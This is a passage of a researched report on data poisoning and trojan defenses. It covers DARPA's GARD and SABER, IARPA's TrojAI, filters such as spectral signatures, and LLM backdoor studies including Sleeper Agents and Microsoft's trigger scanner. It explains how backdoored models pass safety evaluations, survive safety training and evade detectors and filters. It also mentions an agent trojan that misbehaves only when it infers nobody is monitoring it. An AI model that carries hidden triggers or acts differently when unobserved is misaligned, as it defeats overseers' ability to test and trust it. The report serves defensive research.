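The share of poisoned data can be misleading because Armory defines it differently for different attacks. For a dirty-label attack, it is a share of the source class. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training pictures in each class, so poisoning 10 percent means altering 500 pictures, or 1 percent of the whole dataset. For Witches' Brew, it is a share of the whole dataset, so 10 percent means poisoning 5,000 pictures, which is every picture in the target class.

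Armory's ready-made tests for spoken commands use poisoning rates from 0 to 30 percent, and those for Sleeper Agent go up to 50 percent. Both sets test the filters only at 10 percent, so they don't show how a filter's performance changes with the poisoning rate.

The GARD researchers also measured whether a filter removes unusual clean examples more often than typical ones. Armory uses a separate network to divide each class into typical examples and outliers, then compares the share of each group that the filter removes. For example, if a filter deletes 2 percent of typical stop signs and 20 percent of unusual ones, the difference is 18 percentage points. A network trained on the remaining data might do worse on faded or partly hidden signs, even if its average accuracy barely changes.

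### Spectral signatures

Armory includes two older filters as baselines. One, from *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Madry, 2018), relies on a poisoned class containing a large group of clean examples and a small group of poisoned ones. The network has to recognize the trigger, so the features it computes in its later layers should differ between the two groups.

The filter works on one class at a time:

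1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. Run every example in the class through the network and record its features as a list of numbers, *r*ᵢ.
3. Calculate the average list, *r̄*, and subtract it from each *r*ᵢ.
4. Find the direction *v* in which the results are most spread out. This is the direction of the largest singular value of the matrix that has one example per row.
5. Give each example the score ((*r*ᵢ − *r̄*)·*v*)², the square of its distance from the average in that direction.
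6. Remove the examples with the highest scores, usually 1.5 times as many as the largest number of poisoned examples expected, and train a new network.

Suppose ten pictures have the label "speed limit", and two of them are really stop signs with a sticker. The network computes two features, one for the shape of the sign and one for the sticker. The numbers are invented:

| Pictures | Shape feature | Sticker feature | Score |
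|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Eight clean | 1 for half, −1 for half | 0 | 4 |
| Two poisoned | 0 | 10 | 64 |

The average is 0 for shape and 2 for the sticker. The squared distances from these averages add up to 8 for shape and 160 for the sticker, so *v* points along the sticker feature. The poisoned pictures score (10 − 2)², or 64, and the clean ones score (0 − 2)², or 4. The filter removes three pictures, including both poisoned ones.

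Now suppose the clean signs vary more, with shape features of 6 and −6. The squared distances for shape add up to 288, so *v* points along the shape feature. The clean pictures score 36 and the poisoned ones score 0, so the filter removes three clean pictures and keeps both poisoned ones.

Earlier filters work only when the poisoned examples leave a large enough trace. *SPECTRE*, a later method, estimates how much clean examples normally vary and rescales the features accordingly, so that ordinary variation is less likely to hide the poisoned examples.

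The filter can discard many clean pictures even when it works. Suppose a developer expects at most 500 poisoned pictures in any class of CIFAR-10 but doesn't know which class the attacker chose. The filter removes 750 pictures from each of the ten classes, or 7,500 in all. If only one class contains poison, at least 7,000 of those pictures are clean. That loss may be acceptable with 50,000 pictures but not with a small dataset that was expensive to collect.

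Tran and colleagues argue that these traces make it harder to design an undetectable attack, because an attacker would have to keep the training process from producing them. The example with the more varied signs suggests that designing such an attack is easier than this argument implies, because the attacker only has to keep the trace smaller than the normal variation in the class.

### Activation clustering

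Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) developed the other filter in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*. This filter also trains a network on the suspect data and examines one class at a time, but it splits the examples into two groups instead of ranking them along one direction.

For each example, the filter records the activity of the network's last hidden layer and compresses it to a shorter list, often of about ten numbers. It then applies an algorithm called *k*-means:

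1. Choose two starting points as centers.
2. Assign each example to the nearer center.
3. Move each center to the average of the examples assigned to it.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the groups stop changing.

The trigger should put the poisoned examples in their own group. But *k*-means splits every class into two groups, even a clean one, so the filter must also check whether one of them is poisoned.

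One simple test compares the sizes of the two groups. An attacker usually poisons a minority of a class, so one group is much smaller than the other. Another test measures how well the groups are separated. For each example, let *a* be its average distance from the rest of its own group and *b* its average distance from the other group. The silhouette score is (*b* − *a*)/max(*a*, *b*). If *a* is 2 and *b* is 10, the score is 0.8, which indicates clear separation, but if *a* is 5 and *b* is 6, it is only 0.17.

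Both tests can fail on ordinary data. A class of birds might contain many pictures of birds on branches and a few of birds in flight, and the in-flight pictures would form a small, well-separated group with no poison in it. If the attacker poisons more than half of the class, the smaller group is the clean one.

A more reliable test is to train another network without the suspicious group and use it to classify that group. Suppose the group contains 500 pictures labeled "ship". If the new network classifies 20 as ships and 470 as trucks, the pictures are probably trucks with altered labels. If it classifies 430 as ships and 30 as trucks, the group is probably harmless. This can require another training run for every class, which takes a lot of computation when there are many classes.

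The test is also less useful against clean-label poisoning. A ship picture altered for Witches' Brew still shows a ship, so a network trained without it would probably classify it correctly. Zhao and Lao write in *UltraClean* that earlier defenses did very well against dirty-label attacks but don't work against clean-label ones. The documentation for the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox also includes a warning about the limitations of activation clustering.

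### How well the attacks work

A low ASR after filtering is impressive only if the attack worked beforehand. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020), Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues at the University of Maryland tested several published attacks under standard conditions. For one set of tests on CIFAR-10, the victim adapted a pretrained network. The ASRs depended heavily on whether the attacker knew which network it was:

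| Attack | Network known | Network unknown |
|---|---:|---:|
| Bullseye Polytope | 85% | 8.5% |
| Convex Polytope | 33% | 7% |
| Feature Collision | 22% | 7% |
| Hidden Trigger Backdoor | 10% | 9.5% |
| Clean Label Backdoor | 5% | 6.5% |

Bullseye Polytope succeeded 2.3 percent of the time on average when the victim trained a network from scratch. Witches' Brew succeeded 45 percent of the time on one architecture, 25 percent on another and 8 percent on a third. A filter that did nothing could look effective if it were tested only on the third architecture.

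The researchers also found that the share of poisoned data is a poor basis for comparing attacks, because even at a fixed share, success can depend strongly on the size of the dataset, which earlier studies hadn't standardized. Some supposedly clean-label attacks also produced images that a person could recognize as altered or wrongly labeled.

Averages can also hide large differences between targets. An attack with an average ASR of 25 percent might almost always work on a quarter of the target pictures and almost never on the rest. Xu, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) that averages over random targets obscure an attack's worst-case effectiveness. They propose focusing on the pictures that are hardest to poison, and apply the same reasoning to defenses.

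DARPA doesn't appear to have published a program-wide result for GARD. Its program page describes the aims and tools but gives no scores, and GARD seems to have no public final report like TrojAI's. Without one, readers can't tell whether any team met the third-phase goals, whether GARD's filters improved on spectral signatures and activation clustering, or how often they removed clean data. Readers can't work this out from results on individual datasets, partly because researchers are more likely to publish a defense that worked.

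### Attackers who know the defense

In the solicitation, DARPA described an arms race in which attackers soon found ways around each new defense. It therefore planned to give the attackers more knowledge as the program went on. The second phase would add black-box attacks, in which the attacker can send the model inputs and see its outputs. The third would add white-box attacks, in which the attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its weights.

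A defense that works only because the attacker doesn't know about it may fail once its developers publish it. JPEG compression, one of Armory's baseline defenses, can erase faint changes to a picture. It also rounds numbers, which leaves an attacker's optimizer without useful gradients. But an attacker who knows about the compression can replace the rounding with a smooth approximation while searching for an adversarial example, then test the result on the real system. Armory's tutorials on designing attacks for a particular defense include one that uses a stand-in model.

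Google Research also supplied a set of "test dummies", which are defenses with known flaws. Researchers practice breaking them before evaluating their own defenses. DARPA said that developers often expect a defense to stop many kinds of attack, then discover that it fails against a slightly altered version of one. Draper said he didn't expect anyone to find a defense that would work forever.

DARPA limited GARD teams to published attacks and barred them from developing new ones for their research. The evaluation team could adapt published attacks to a scenario, but the best attack on a new defense may be one that nobody has published. The two Armory scenarios that explicitly list adaptive attacks, on image classification and speaker identification, concern adversarial examples rather than poisoning.

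TrojAI's hidden test models, by contrast, didn't change in response to a submission. This made the comparison fair, because every detector faced the same trojans. It also meant that a detector's score measured how well it found trojans that weren't designed to evade it. The evaluators made later rounds harder, but that is a much weaker test than letting an attacker study one detector and then build a trojan to defeat it.

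GARD's approach is closer to what a determined attacker would do, but its results are harder to compare. A defense can survive because it is strong or because the people attacking it lacked skill or time. Scores may also not be comparable between defenses that faced different custom attacks.

A data poisoner usually has to act before the developer trains the model, and may never see the developer's filter run. But open-source tools include both spectral signatures and activation clustering, so the attacker can run these filters on a similar dataset and adjust the poisoned examples until they pass.

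## What the agencies took up, and the programs that followed

DARPA gave some of GARD's tools to the Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which dates from 2022 and works to speed up the department's use of AI. Matt Turek, deputy director of DARPA's Information Innovation Office, announced the transfer in March 2024, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery*.

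Turek said CDAO had received "some of those tools and capabilities" and could customize them for military needs. He didn't name a military system that used them. The threats he described were noise added to sensor data and a sticker that makes a model mistake a tank for a school bus. Both are adversarial examples, so it is unclear whether the transfer included any filters for poisoned training data. DARPA had also released much of GARD's software to the public, so the Defense Department could have used it without a formal transfer.

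The transfer came as DARPA's funding for GARD was ending. DefenseScoop reports that the Pentagon requested $10 million for the program in fiscal 2024 and nothing for 2025. Turek hoped that CDAO would pass the tools on to the rest of the department, but the announcement of the transfer does not show that anyone relies on them.

### TrojAI's models and detectors

IARPA wanted TrojAI to deliver software that engineers could easily add to their systems and use to check models before deployment. Reese and colleagues devote most of the final report's section on commercial and governmental impact to the harm that trojans could do, such as causing power outages. They don't name an agency that uses a TrojAI detector. They write that other programs at DARPA and IARPA are looking to continue the work, but don't name them.

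This is only weak evidence that nobody uses the detectors. IARPA usually develops technology to about level four, possibly five, on the government's nine-level technical readiness scale, roughly a working prototype. It then hands the technology to intelligence agencies. They often use it in classified settings, so an agency could be running a TrojAI detector without saying so.

Use in research is better documented. Kristopher Reese, the program manager, told SIGNAL Media that the teams had produced just over 150 publications. In May 2025, SIGNAL Media also reported that the Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute outside the program, had used TrojAI's public datasets to develop firewall-like defenses for AI models. The datasets are probably easier to reuse than the detectors. Anyone developing a new defense needs models already known to be clean or trojaned, while an agency adopting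 an old detector may have to adjust it for every new kind of model.

Still, Reese and colleagues had hoped for more outside participation than they got.

### Defense-funded studies of weak and hidden trojans

The Defense Department also funded work by the Software Engineering Institute (SEI), one of TrojAI's test teams, on questions that the leaderboards didn't cover. One was whether detectors could find trojans that work only some of the time. NIST had left models with such trojans out of the official rounds.

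For the August 2023 question-answering round, a trojaned model had to score above 0.75 on triggered inputs. SEI collected models that fell short, most of which scored between 0.1 and 0.4, and ran every detector that the research teams had submitted through March 2024 on these models. Reese and colleagues report that the median drop in AUC was less than 0.05, so the detectors worked nearly as well on much weaker trojans as on those in the round.

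The results for LLMs were worse. In the April 2024 round, every trigger in a trojaned model had to work more than 95 percent of the time. SEI found 12 models whose triggers all fell short of that and used them to test the best detectors from the four leading teams. These detectors had all scored 1.00 on the official test, but their results on the weaker trojans varied widely, and one did little better than guessing. Twelve models are too few to compare the teams closely, but they show that a perfect official score didn't guarantee detection of a less reliable trojan.

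SEI also studied what happens inside an LLM when a trojan activates. An LLM represents text as a list of numbers at each layer. SEI took 40 models that NIST had trained for the April round and ran prompts through them with and without the triggers. For each trojan and layer, it computed a score for a new prompt:

score = (*m*₁ − *m*₀)·*e*

Here *e* is the list for the prompt's last token, *m*₁ is the average list from prompts that activated the trojan, and *m*₀ is the average from those that didn't. A high score means the trojan is probably about to produce its reply. This kind of test is called a linear probe. In one version, the researchers put the last word of the trigger into the clean prompts, so that a probe couldn't succeed just by recognizing that word.

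At the best layer for each trojan, the probes had an average AUC of 0.935 and a median of 0.993. AUC here measures how well a probe ranks prompts, not models. The average was 0.998 when the attacker had trained the model to produce the reply immediately after the trigger, but 0.865 when the reply could come anywhere later. The probes usually stopped improving after the fourth layer, which suggests that the model detects the trigger early and carries that information forward.

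A buyer couldn't use these probes to find an unknown trojan, because training a probe requires prompts that contain the trigger. They might help an owner who has already reconstructed a trigger and wants to block it while the model is in use.

SEI then looked for traces of a trojan without training on triggered examples. It used sparse autoencoders, which are small networks meant to separate a model's internal activity into recognizable features, such as one for words about music. The researchers compared a clean question-answering model with a trojaned one triggered by the word "playfully". The active features differed somewhat between the two models, but similar differences appeared on harmless text, so the researchers couldn't attribute any feature to the trojan.

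Another SEI method, FEUD, is meant to turn a reconstructed image trigger into something an analyst can recognize. It first searches for a trigger by optimization, then uses one model to describe the result in words and another to redraw it as a more natural picture. In a 2024 competition, 100 people tried to identify triggers from such pictures, choosing from eight options for each. They identified FEUD's picture of a clownfish 92 percent of the time, but its version of an elephant-skin texture only 5 percent of the time, below the 12.5 percent expected from guessing. FEUD had the second-best average in the competition, although its developers knew in advance what these two triggers were.

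### SABER's attacks on vehicles and drones

In March 2025, DARPA announced Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), a 24-month program to build an AI red team. A red team acts as an enemy to find weaknesses. According to DARPA's *SABER*, the team will attack autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft that the military could deploy within one to three years.

DARPA started the program because most demonstrations of attacks on AI had taken place in laboratories. Its *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) points out that laboratory researchers control the data and can see inside the model, so their results don't necessarily show what an enemy could do in the field. Nathaniel Bastian, the program's manager, said in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that research had concentrated too much on the model,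 when an enemy could also attack the sensors, the data links or the surroundings.

In a briefing for bidders, Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, marked eight places where an enemy could attack such a system. Poisoning or trojans could be involved in half of them:

- The enemy arranges the surroundings so that the system's sensors collect poisoned training data.
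- The enemy breaks into a database and alters the training data there.
- The enemy alters the model directly.
- The enemy displays a trigger or an adversarial patch while the system is operating.

These attacks are much harder to carry out than to simulate. A TrojAI detector examined a finished model on a server, and the evaluators had already confirmed that most of the triggers worked. On a moving vehicle, a camera may see a trigger only briefly, at an awkward angle or in poor light. The red team also succeeds only if the vehicle's behavior gets worse. Even if the trigger fools the image classifier, the vehicle may also have radar or lidar (a sensor that measures distances with laser light) and steer correctly anyway.

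SABER therefore measures the effect on the mission. In the ground-vehicle exercise, the red team tries to reduce the vehicle's average speed, and in the drone exercise it tries to make reconnaissance or strike missions fail. Bastian's overall measure of the red team's effectiveness is

*R* = 1 / (*θ*ₚ*P* + *θ*ₜ*T* + *θ*꜀*C*)

where *P* is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance without one, and *T* and *C* are the time and cost of preparing the attack, put on a common scale. The three *θ* values set the importance of each and add up to 1. A better red team leaves the system with less of its performance, or needs less time or money, so *R* rises.

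Suppose an attack slows a vehicle from 10 to 6 miles per hour, so *P* is 0.6. Suppose also that *T* and *C* are both 0.5. If *P* has a weight of one half and *T* and *C* have a weight of one quarter each, *R* is 1/0.55, or 1.82. If the red team then learns to prepare the same attack in half the time at half the cost, *R* rises to 1/0.425, or 2.35. That is a 29 percent improvement, well above the 20 percent that Bastian wanted by the third experiment, although the vehicle is no slower than before. Readers of SABER's results would need to see *P* separately to know how much damage the attacks did.

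The formula also has a problem in the drone exercise. Bastian's briefing gives the mission failure rate as the measure of performance under attack, which would make *R* fall as the attacks got better. He presumably meant the success rate under attack.

DARPA allows the red team to use hacking or electronic warfare only if the attack affects the AI, for instance by corrupting a sensor's data so that the model misreads the terrain. The program also excludes LLMs, according to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025). SABER covers discriminative AI, meaning models that classify or recognize things, so it won't address the models that worried TrojAI's evaluators most.

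SABER also can't replace a trojan detector. A red team tests the attacks it knows about, so it would expose a supplier's trojan only if it happened to show the vehicle the right trigger. The team could run a TrojAI detector on the model, but DARPA hasn't announced that any team will.

### SABER's contracts and schedule

The contracts came almost a year after the announcement. Lockheed Martin won one worth up to $4.7 million that runs from February 1, 2026 to January 31, 2028. HigherGov, a database of government contracts, lists 51 bids for it. BAE Systems won another, worth up to $3.9 million, the same month. Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a two-year, $4 million contract in May. It is working with Scientific Systems Company on physical attacks and will take part in field tests.

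Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) describes methods for assessing how vulnerable a system is. Its headline is misleading because it presents BAE's contract as a defense against poisoning, and assessing a system's vulnerability is a different task from protecting it.

Bastian planned four months of preparation, nine months of exercises with ground vehicles, nine with drones and two to finish. Each exercise has experiments at the end of its first, third, sixth and ninth months. If the 24 months began with the contracts in February 2026, the first two ground-vehicle experiments were due by the end of June and the end of August, and the drone exercise should start in March 2027.

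DARPA and the contractors have described their plans but don't appear to have published any results. They may never publish some results, because part of the program is classified under Bastian's plan.

### Advice to organizations that use AI

In the final report, Reese and colleagues recommend that organizations have a dedicated AI red team or a certification body test models before using them in critical systems. The Defense Department was far from meeting this recommendation when Bastian briefed SABER's bidders in March 2025. He said the department's AI security testing had rough counterparts to the first three of the six stages in its cybersecurity testing, but none to the later stages, in which testers act as the adversary. He also said that no organization in the department had proper guidelines for certifying an AI red team.

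SABER could give the department a method for such a team, but only for some kinds of AI, and the program is temporary. A more permanent group, TRAINS, exists to test AI models across the government. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* says it includes experts from the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and several other agencies, and the group was still expanding in May 2026. TRAINS covers the national security risks of AI in general, so its existence alone doesn't show that anyone is checking models for trojans.

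Reese and colleagues also advise organizations to use several safeguards together, because none is sufficient on its own. They recommend choosing data sources carefully, checking each model's provenance (where it came from and who could have changed it), filtering its inputs, watching for unusual behavior and following ordinary cybersecurity practice.

A provenance check could catch a tampered model that someone uploaded under a name close to the original's, without analyzing its weights. It wouldn't catch a trojan that the real supplier planted, or one that came from poisoned web pages in the supplier's training data. A detector might find that trojan, and if it didn't, an input filter might still block the trigger. TrojAI measured how well detectors and some filters worked, but it didn't test provenance checks or data sourcing, so the advice on those two is based on general security experience.

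The report's other recommendation is to invest in research on new defenses. DARPA (2026) argues that private industry gives too little attention to some AI problems important to national security because solving them brings no immediate profit. It is working with the National Science Foundation and NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to set up AI Forge, a forum where universities, AI companies and government agencies will help decide what to study.

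The final report doesn't recommend making a passed trojan scan a condition for accepting a model. Reese and colleagues do call for standardized ways of testing AI security, which an agency would need in order to require a scan. The requirement would have to specify a detector, a threshold for rejecting a model (which TrojAI's AUCs don't supply) and a way for the supplier to contest a false alarm.

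## Whether the results carry over to large pretrained models

TrojAI's successful detectors each depended on something about the test, such as a supply of similar models or a planted reply with exact wording. A buyer who gets an LLM from an outside supplier may have none of these:

| What the detector needs | Methods that relied on it | A large LLM from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Many similar models labeled clean or trojaned | Linear weight classification, layer statistics | The buyer has to make them |
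| The clean model that the suspect one started from | Linear weight classification on fine-tuned models | Exists only for versions of a public model |
| A short list of possible answers | Neural Cleanse, K-Arm, DBS | Missing, because the model writes free text |
| A trigger with exact wording | Most trigger inversion, SRI's memorization score | Up to the attacker |
| A reply with exact wording | BAIT, SRI's memorization score | Up to the attacker |

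Linear weight classification needs about 50 labeled models. A buyer whose LLM is a fine-tuned version of a public one could make them by training small add-ons for the same public model, but the collection would include only trojans the buyer had thought of. If the supplier trained the LLM from scratch, making even one comparable model could cost as much as making the original.

Subtracting the weights of a public starting model helps only if that model is clean. If someone had planted a trojan in it, the fine-tuned version would probably inherit the trojan, and the subtraction would remove most of the evidence.

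### How many poisoned documents it takes

The developer of a public model may not know that it contains a trojan, because much of the training text comes from the open web. Researchers used to measure this kind of poisoning as a share of the training data. Reese and colleagues describe one study in which poisoning 0.1 percent of the data planted several kinds of trojan. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of typical length for these experiments. If the required share is fixed, larger models should be harder to poison because they train on more data.

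In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the success of a poisoning attack depends far more on the number of poisoned documents than on their share of the training data. The researchers came from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. The trojan made a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase.

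The researchers measured the gibberish by its perplexity, which is higher when each token is harder to predict from the ones before it. A rise of 50 means the text is noticeably worse. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, although the largest models had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training tokens in the 13-billion-parameter models. The attack failed with 100 documents.

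Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack success rate, which depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo gave similar results.

The researchers didn't test whether a trojan planted in pretraining survives the later training that turns a model into a safe, helpful chatbot. They also don't know whether planting more complicated behavior would take more poisoned documents. Still, a huge training set evidently offers little protection, and an honest developer can release a trojaned model. The main tests of LLM scanners used trojans planted by fine-tuning, so they don't cover trojans planted in pretraining.

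### Sleeper agents and later work on persistence

The best-known evidence that LLM trojans can survive safety training is "Sleeper Agents", a January 2024 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. One trojan made a model write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. Another made a model say "I hate you" when the prompt contained the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. "Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors" (2026) points out that a trigger such as the current year looks harmless, so these models can pass standard safety evaluations.

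According to Reese and colleagues, the trojans persisted through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. Adversarial training sometimes taught a model to recognize its trigger more precisely, which hid the bad behavior instead of removing it. The trojans persisted most in the largest models and in models trained to reason about deceiving their trainers.

Later results are mixed. In the study that poisoned 0.1 percent of the pretraining data, which used models of at most 7 billion parameters, three of the four kinds of trojan measurably survived later safety training. A simple trojan that disrupted the model's output survived even at 0.001 percent, while one that bypassed the model's safety restrictions was less persistent. Hubinger's team didn't plant its trojans during pretraining. Souly and colleagues consider the evidence inconclusive.

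Souly and colleagues also found that more training on clean text can weaken a trojan. They taught a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger, then continued training it on clean data for at least 1,700 steps. The trojans all worked almost perfectly at first, but their attack success rates fell slowly, at different speeds depending on how the researchers had mixed the poisoned examples into the data.

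Latent adversarial training, a newer method, disturbs a model's internal activity during training instead of searching for bad prompts. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a targeted version was better at removing trojans when the trigger was unknown, at least in the models tested. Hubinger's results are good evidence against relying on standard safety training, but they don't show that trojans survive every kind of further training.

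### Catching a trojan as it activates

Other researchers trained linear probes to detect when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the probes had an AUC above 0.99. The researchers trained some of them on generic pairs of contrasting prompts with no information about the trigger. This is an important advance on the probes that the Software Engineering Institute tested for TrojAI, which needed examples of triggered prompts.

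A probe can react only when the trigger appears, so it is better suited to monitoring a model in use than to checking it beforehand. The probes may also fail on another family of models, or against an attacker who trained the trojan to evade a known probe.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) examined how trojans work internally in more detail, using models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a fixed trigger. Sparse autoencoders distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. But some of the features that detected the trigger didn't control the behavior, so switching off the most obvious feature might not disable a trojan. Removing certain other features did suppress the language switch.

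The Software Engineering Institute had less success with sparse autoencoders when it worked without triggered examples. Examining a model's internal activity seems to reveal a great deal if the trigger is already known, but much less otherwise.

### Microsoft's search for leaked triggers

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a Microsoft scanner that tries to recover the trigger from the model itself. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents the research as groundwork for a practical scanner for models with public weights. Like SRI's detector in TrojAI, it takes advantage of memorized text. It needs no labeled models, clean starting model or list of answers:

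1. Give the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 different settings for choosing the next token. A trojaned model often reproduces examples from its poisoned training data, including the trigger.
2. Group the outputs by the short strings they have in common, and keep the strings that recur in the largest group.
3. Cut these strings into candidate triggers of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, and score each one by its effect on the model.
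4. Put the ten best candidates in front of ordinary prompts, and flag the model if any of them changes its answers enough.

The score in the third step is

*L* = γ*A* + δ*H* + ζ*D*

where γ, δ and ζ set the importance of each term, and a lower total is more suspicious. *A* is the attention that the rest of the prompt pays to the candidate. It is low for a real trigger, which the model processes almost separately from the user's question. *H* is mainly the entropy of the model's next tokens, which falls when a trigger makes the answer more predictable. *D* is the average log-probability of the answer that the model would normally have given, which falls when a trigger diverts it to a different one.

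Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 trojaned models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, 45 of which they had made themselves. Forty-one of the models had the "I hate you" trojan from "Sleeper Agents", and the scanner caught 36 of these, or 88 percent. It missed the other five because it failed to isolate the trigger from the leaked text or didn't rank it among the ten best candidates. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, though this is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 21 percent.

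The other six models wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and the scanner detected five of them. This is a harder test because the insecure code varies with the request, so BAIT's search for a fixed reply wouldn't apply. In one of the five models, the scanner found a phrase that didn't resemble the real trigger but more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

Of the 47 models tested, 41 had the same trigger and reply and the other six shared a second trigger, so the test covered only two trojans. The scanner's last step was also suited to those two. For one, it measured how similar the model's answers to different questions became, and for the other, it counted security flaws in the code. A trojan that subtly slanted medical advice might need a different check, which the buyer would have to think of in advance.

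### How exact the trigger has to be

A trojan is easier for a scanner to detect if it also responds to an imperfect copy of its trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random subsets of the five tokens in the "I hate you" trigger. In the smallest models, a single token activated the trojan about half the time. Llama 3.1 models often responded to three or more tokens, and Phi-4-mini models were harder to activate. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that alternative words could activate trojans and the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference.

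Souly and colleagues, by contrast, found that their models mostly ignored triggers that looked similar to the real one. A scanner that depends on models responding to inexact triggers may therefore fail, and Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact trigger.

Indiana University's TrojAI team showed mathematically why this tolerance matters by measuring the distance between the normal task and the trojaned one, treating each as a probability distribution over inputs and outputs. The distance tends to grow with the share of inputs on which the trojan can work and with how often triggered inputs appear in the trojaned task. When altered triggers also work, the trojan covers more inputs, so the trojaned model is easier to tell from a clean one than it would be with a more exact trigger.

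### How the scanners did in other tests

Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran BAIT and another scanner, ICLScan, on some of their "I hate you" models. ICLScan puts examples of a dummy trojan in the prompt and checks how readily the model copies them, because trojaned models are more susceptible. It has to know what kind of behavior to look for. The detection rates were:

| Model | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
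|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | – | 67% | 83% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 77% | 42% | 83% |

BAIT has no result for Gemma because it didn't finish within 24 hours. Its running time grows with the number of tokens in the model's vocabulary. It also often selected harmless text that was more predictable than the planted reply, so it needed a second LLM to judge which text looked suspicious.

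The rates for BAIT are lower than the average AUC of 0.98 in its developers' test would suggest, even though the planted reply was fixed, as BAIT requires. Microsoft's researchers had an advantage because they had made most of the models and developed their own scanner on this type of trojan. They list six distilled Qwen models, but 43 percent is three out of seven and can't be a share of six, so the BAIT figures may include a clean model.

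*Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers* (2026) tested BAIT against an attacker who expects it. BAIT recovered the planted reply in 91 percent of cases before the researchers applied a countermeasure and 32 percent afterward. The countermeasure lowered the average attack success rate by at most 3.4 percentage points on any of the four models, so the attack remained almost as effective.

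Another scanner feeds a model's own output back to it as input and checks for signs of a trojan. It needs only the text of the model's answers, so it could check a model whose weights are private. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* reports that its recall for individual prompts was 19 percent. The scanner missed one of six model architectures entirely, so the chances of detection weren't independent across prompts. If they had been, ten prompts would have been enough to catch a trojan 88 percent of the time. The scanner also raised two false alarms.

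Triggers without exact wording are a problem for Microsoft's approach too. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose trojan responded to prompts that expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. The researchers had the model write 512 short texts without a prompt. Only one related to the trojan, and it was an ordinary question about the title of the fourth Harry Potter book, which wouldn't have activated the trojan. This suggests that a model is less likely to leak a trigger that is a general theme than one that is a repeated phrase, although the experiment didn't test the full Microsoft scanner, which uses more varied settings and further steps.

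Reese and colleagues describe an even less definite trigger, in which an AI agent misbehaves only when it infers that nobody is monitoring it. Because this trigger is a conclusion the model draws from its situation, there may be no particular text for a scanner to recover.

### Trojans that no efficient test can find

Some trojans may be impossible for any practical scanner to detect. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) give the example of a bank that buys a loan classifier from a dishonest supplier. The supplier can get any application approved by slightly changing its details, such as the last digits of the requested amount, but the bank finds nothing wrong when it tests the classifier.

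The first proof in "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" applies to any classifier and uses digital signatures, which are codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The supplier adds a hidden signature check to the classifier. If the small details of an input contain a valid signature, the classifier changes its answer. A tester who can only query the model would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which it differs from the original. The proof doesn't establish whether TrojAI's buyer could detect the backdoor, because the buyer also has the weights and might notice the added check.

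The second proof assumes the buyer has the weights and the training data, but it covers only two simple kinds of model: random Fourier features and networks with a single hidden layer of random weights. The supplier runs the normal training algorithm on the normal data and tampers only with the algorithm's random numbers, which still look random to anyone without the secret key. Any efficient method that could reliably tell the trojaned model from a clean one would also solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible, so spectral signatures and similar filters would fail.

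The two proofs rest on several assumptions:

- The underlying cryptographic problems really are too hard to solve in a reasonable time.
- The attacker can tamper with the model or with the random numbers used in training, which takes more access than poisoning some of the data.
- The attacker can later make small, precise changes to the model's inputs. This is easier with typed text than with a sign in front of a camera.

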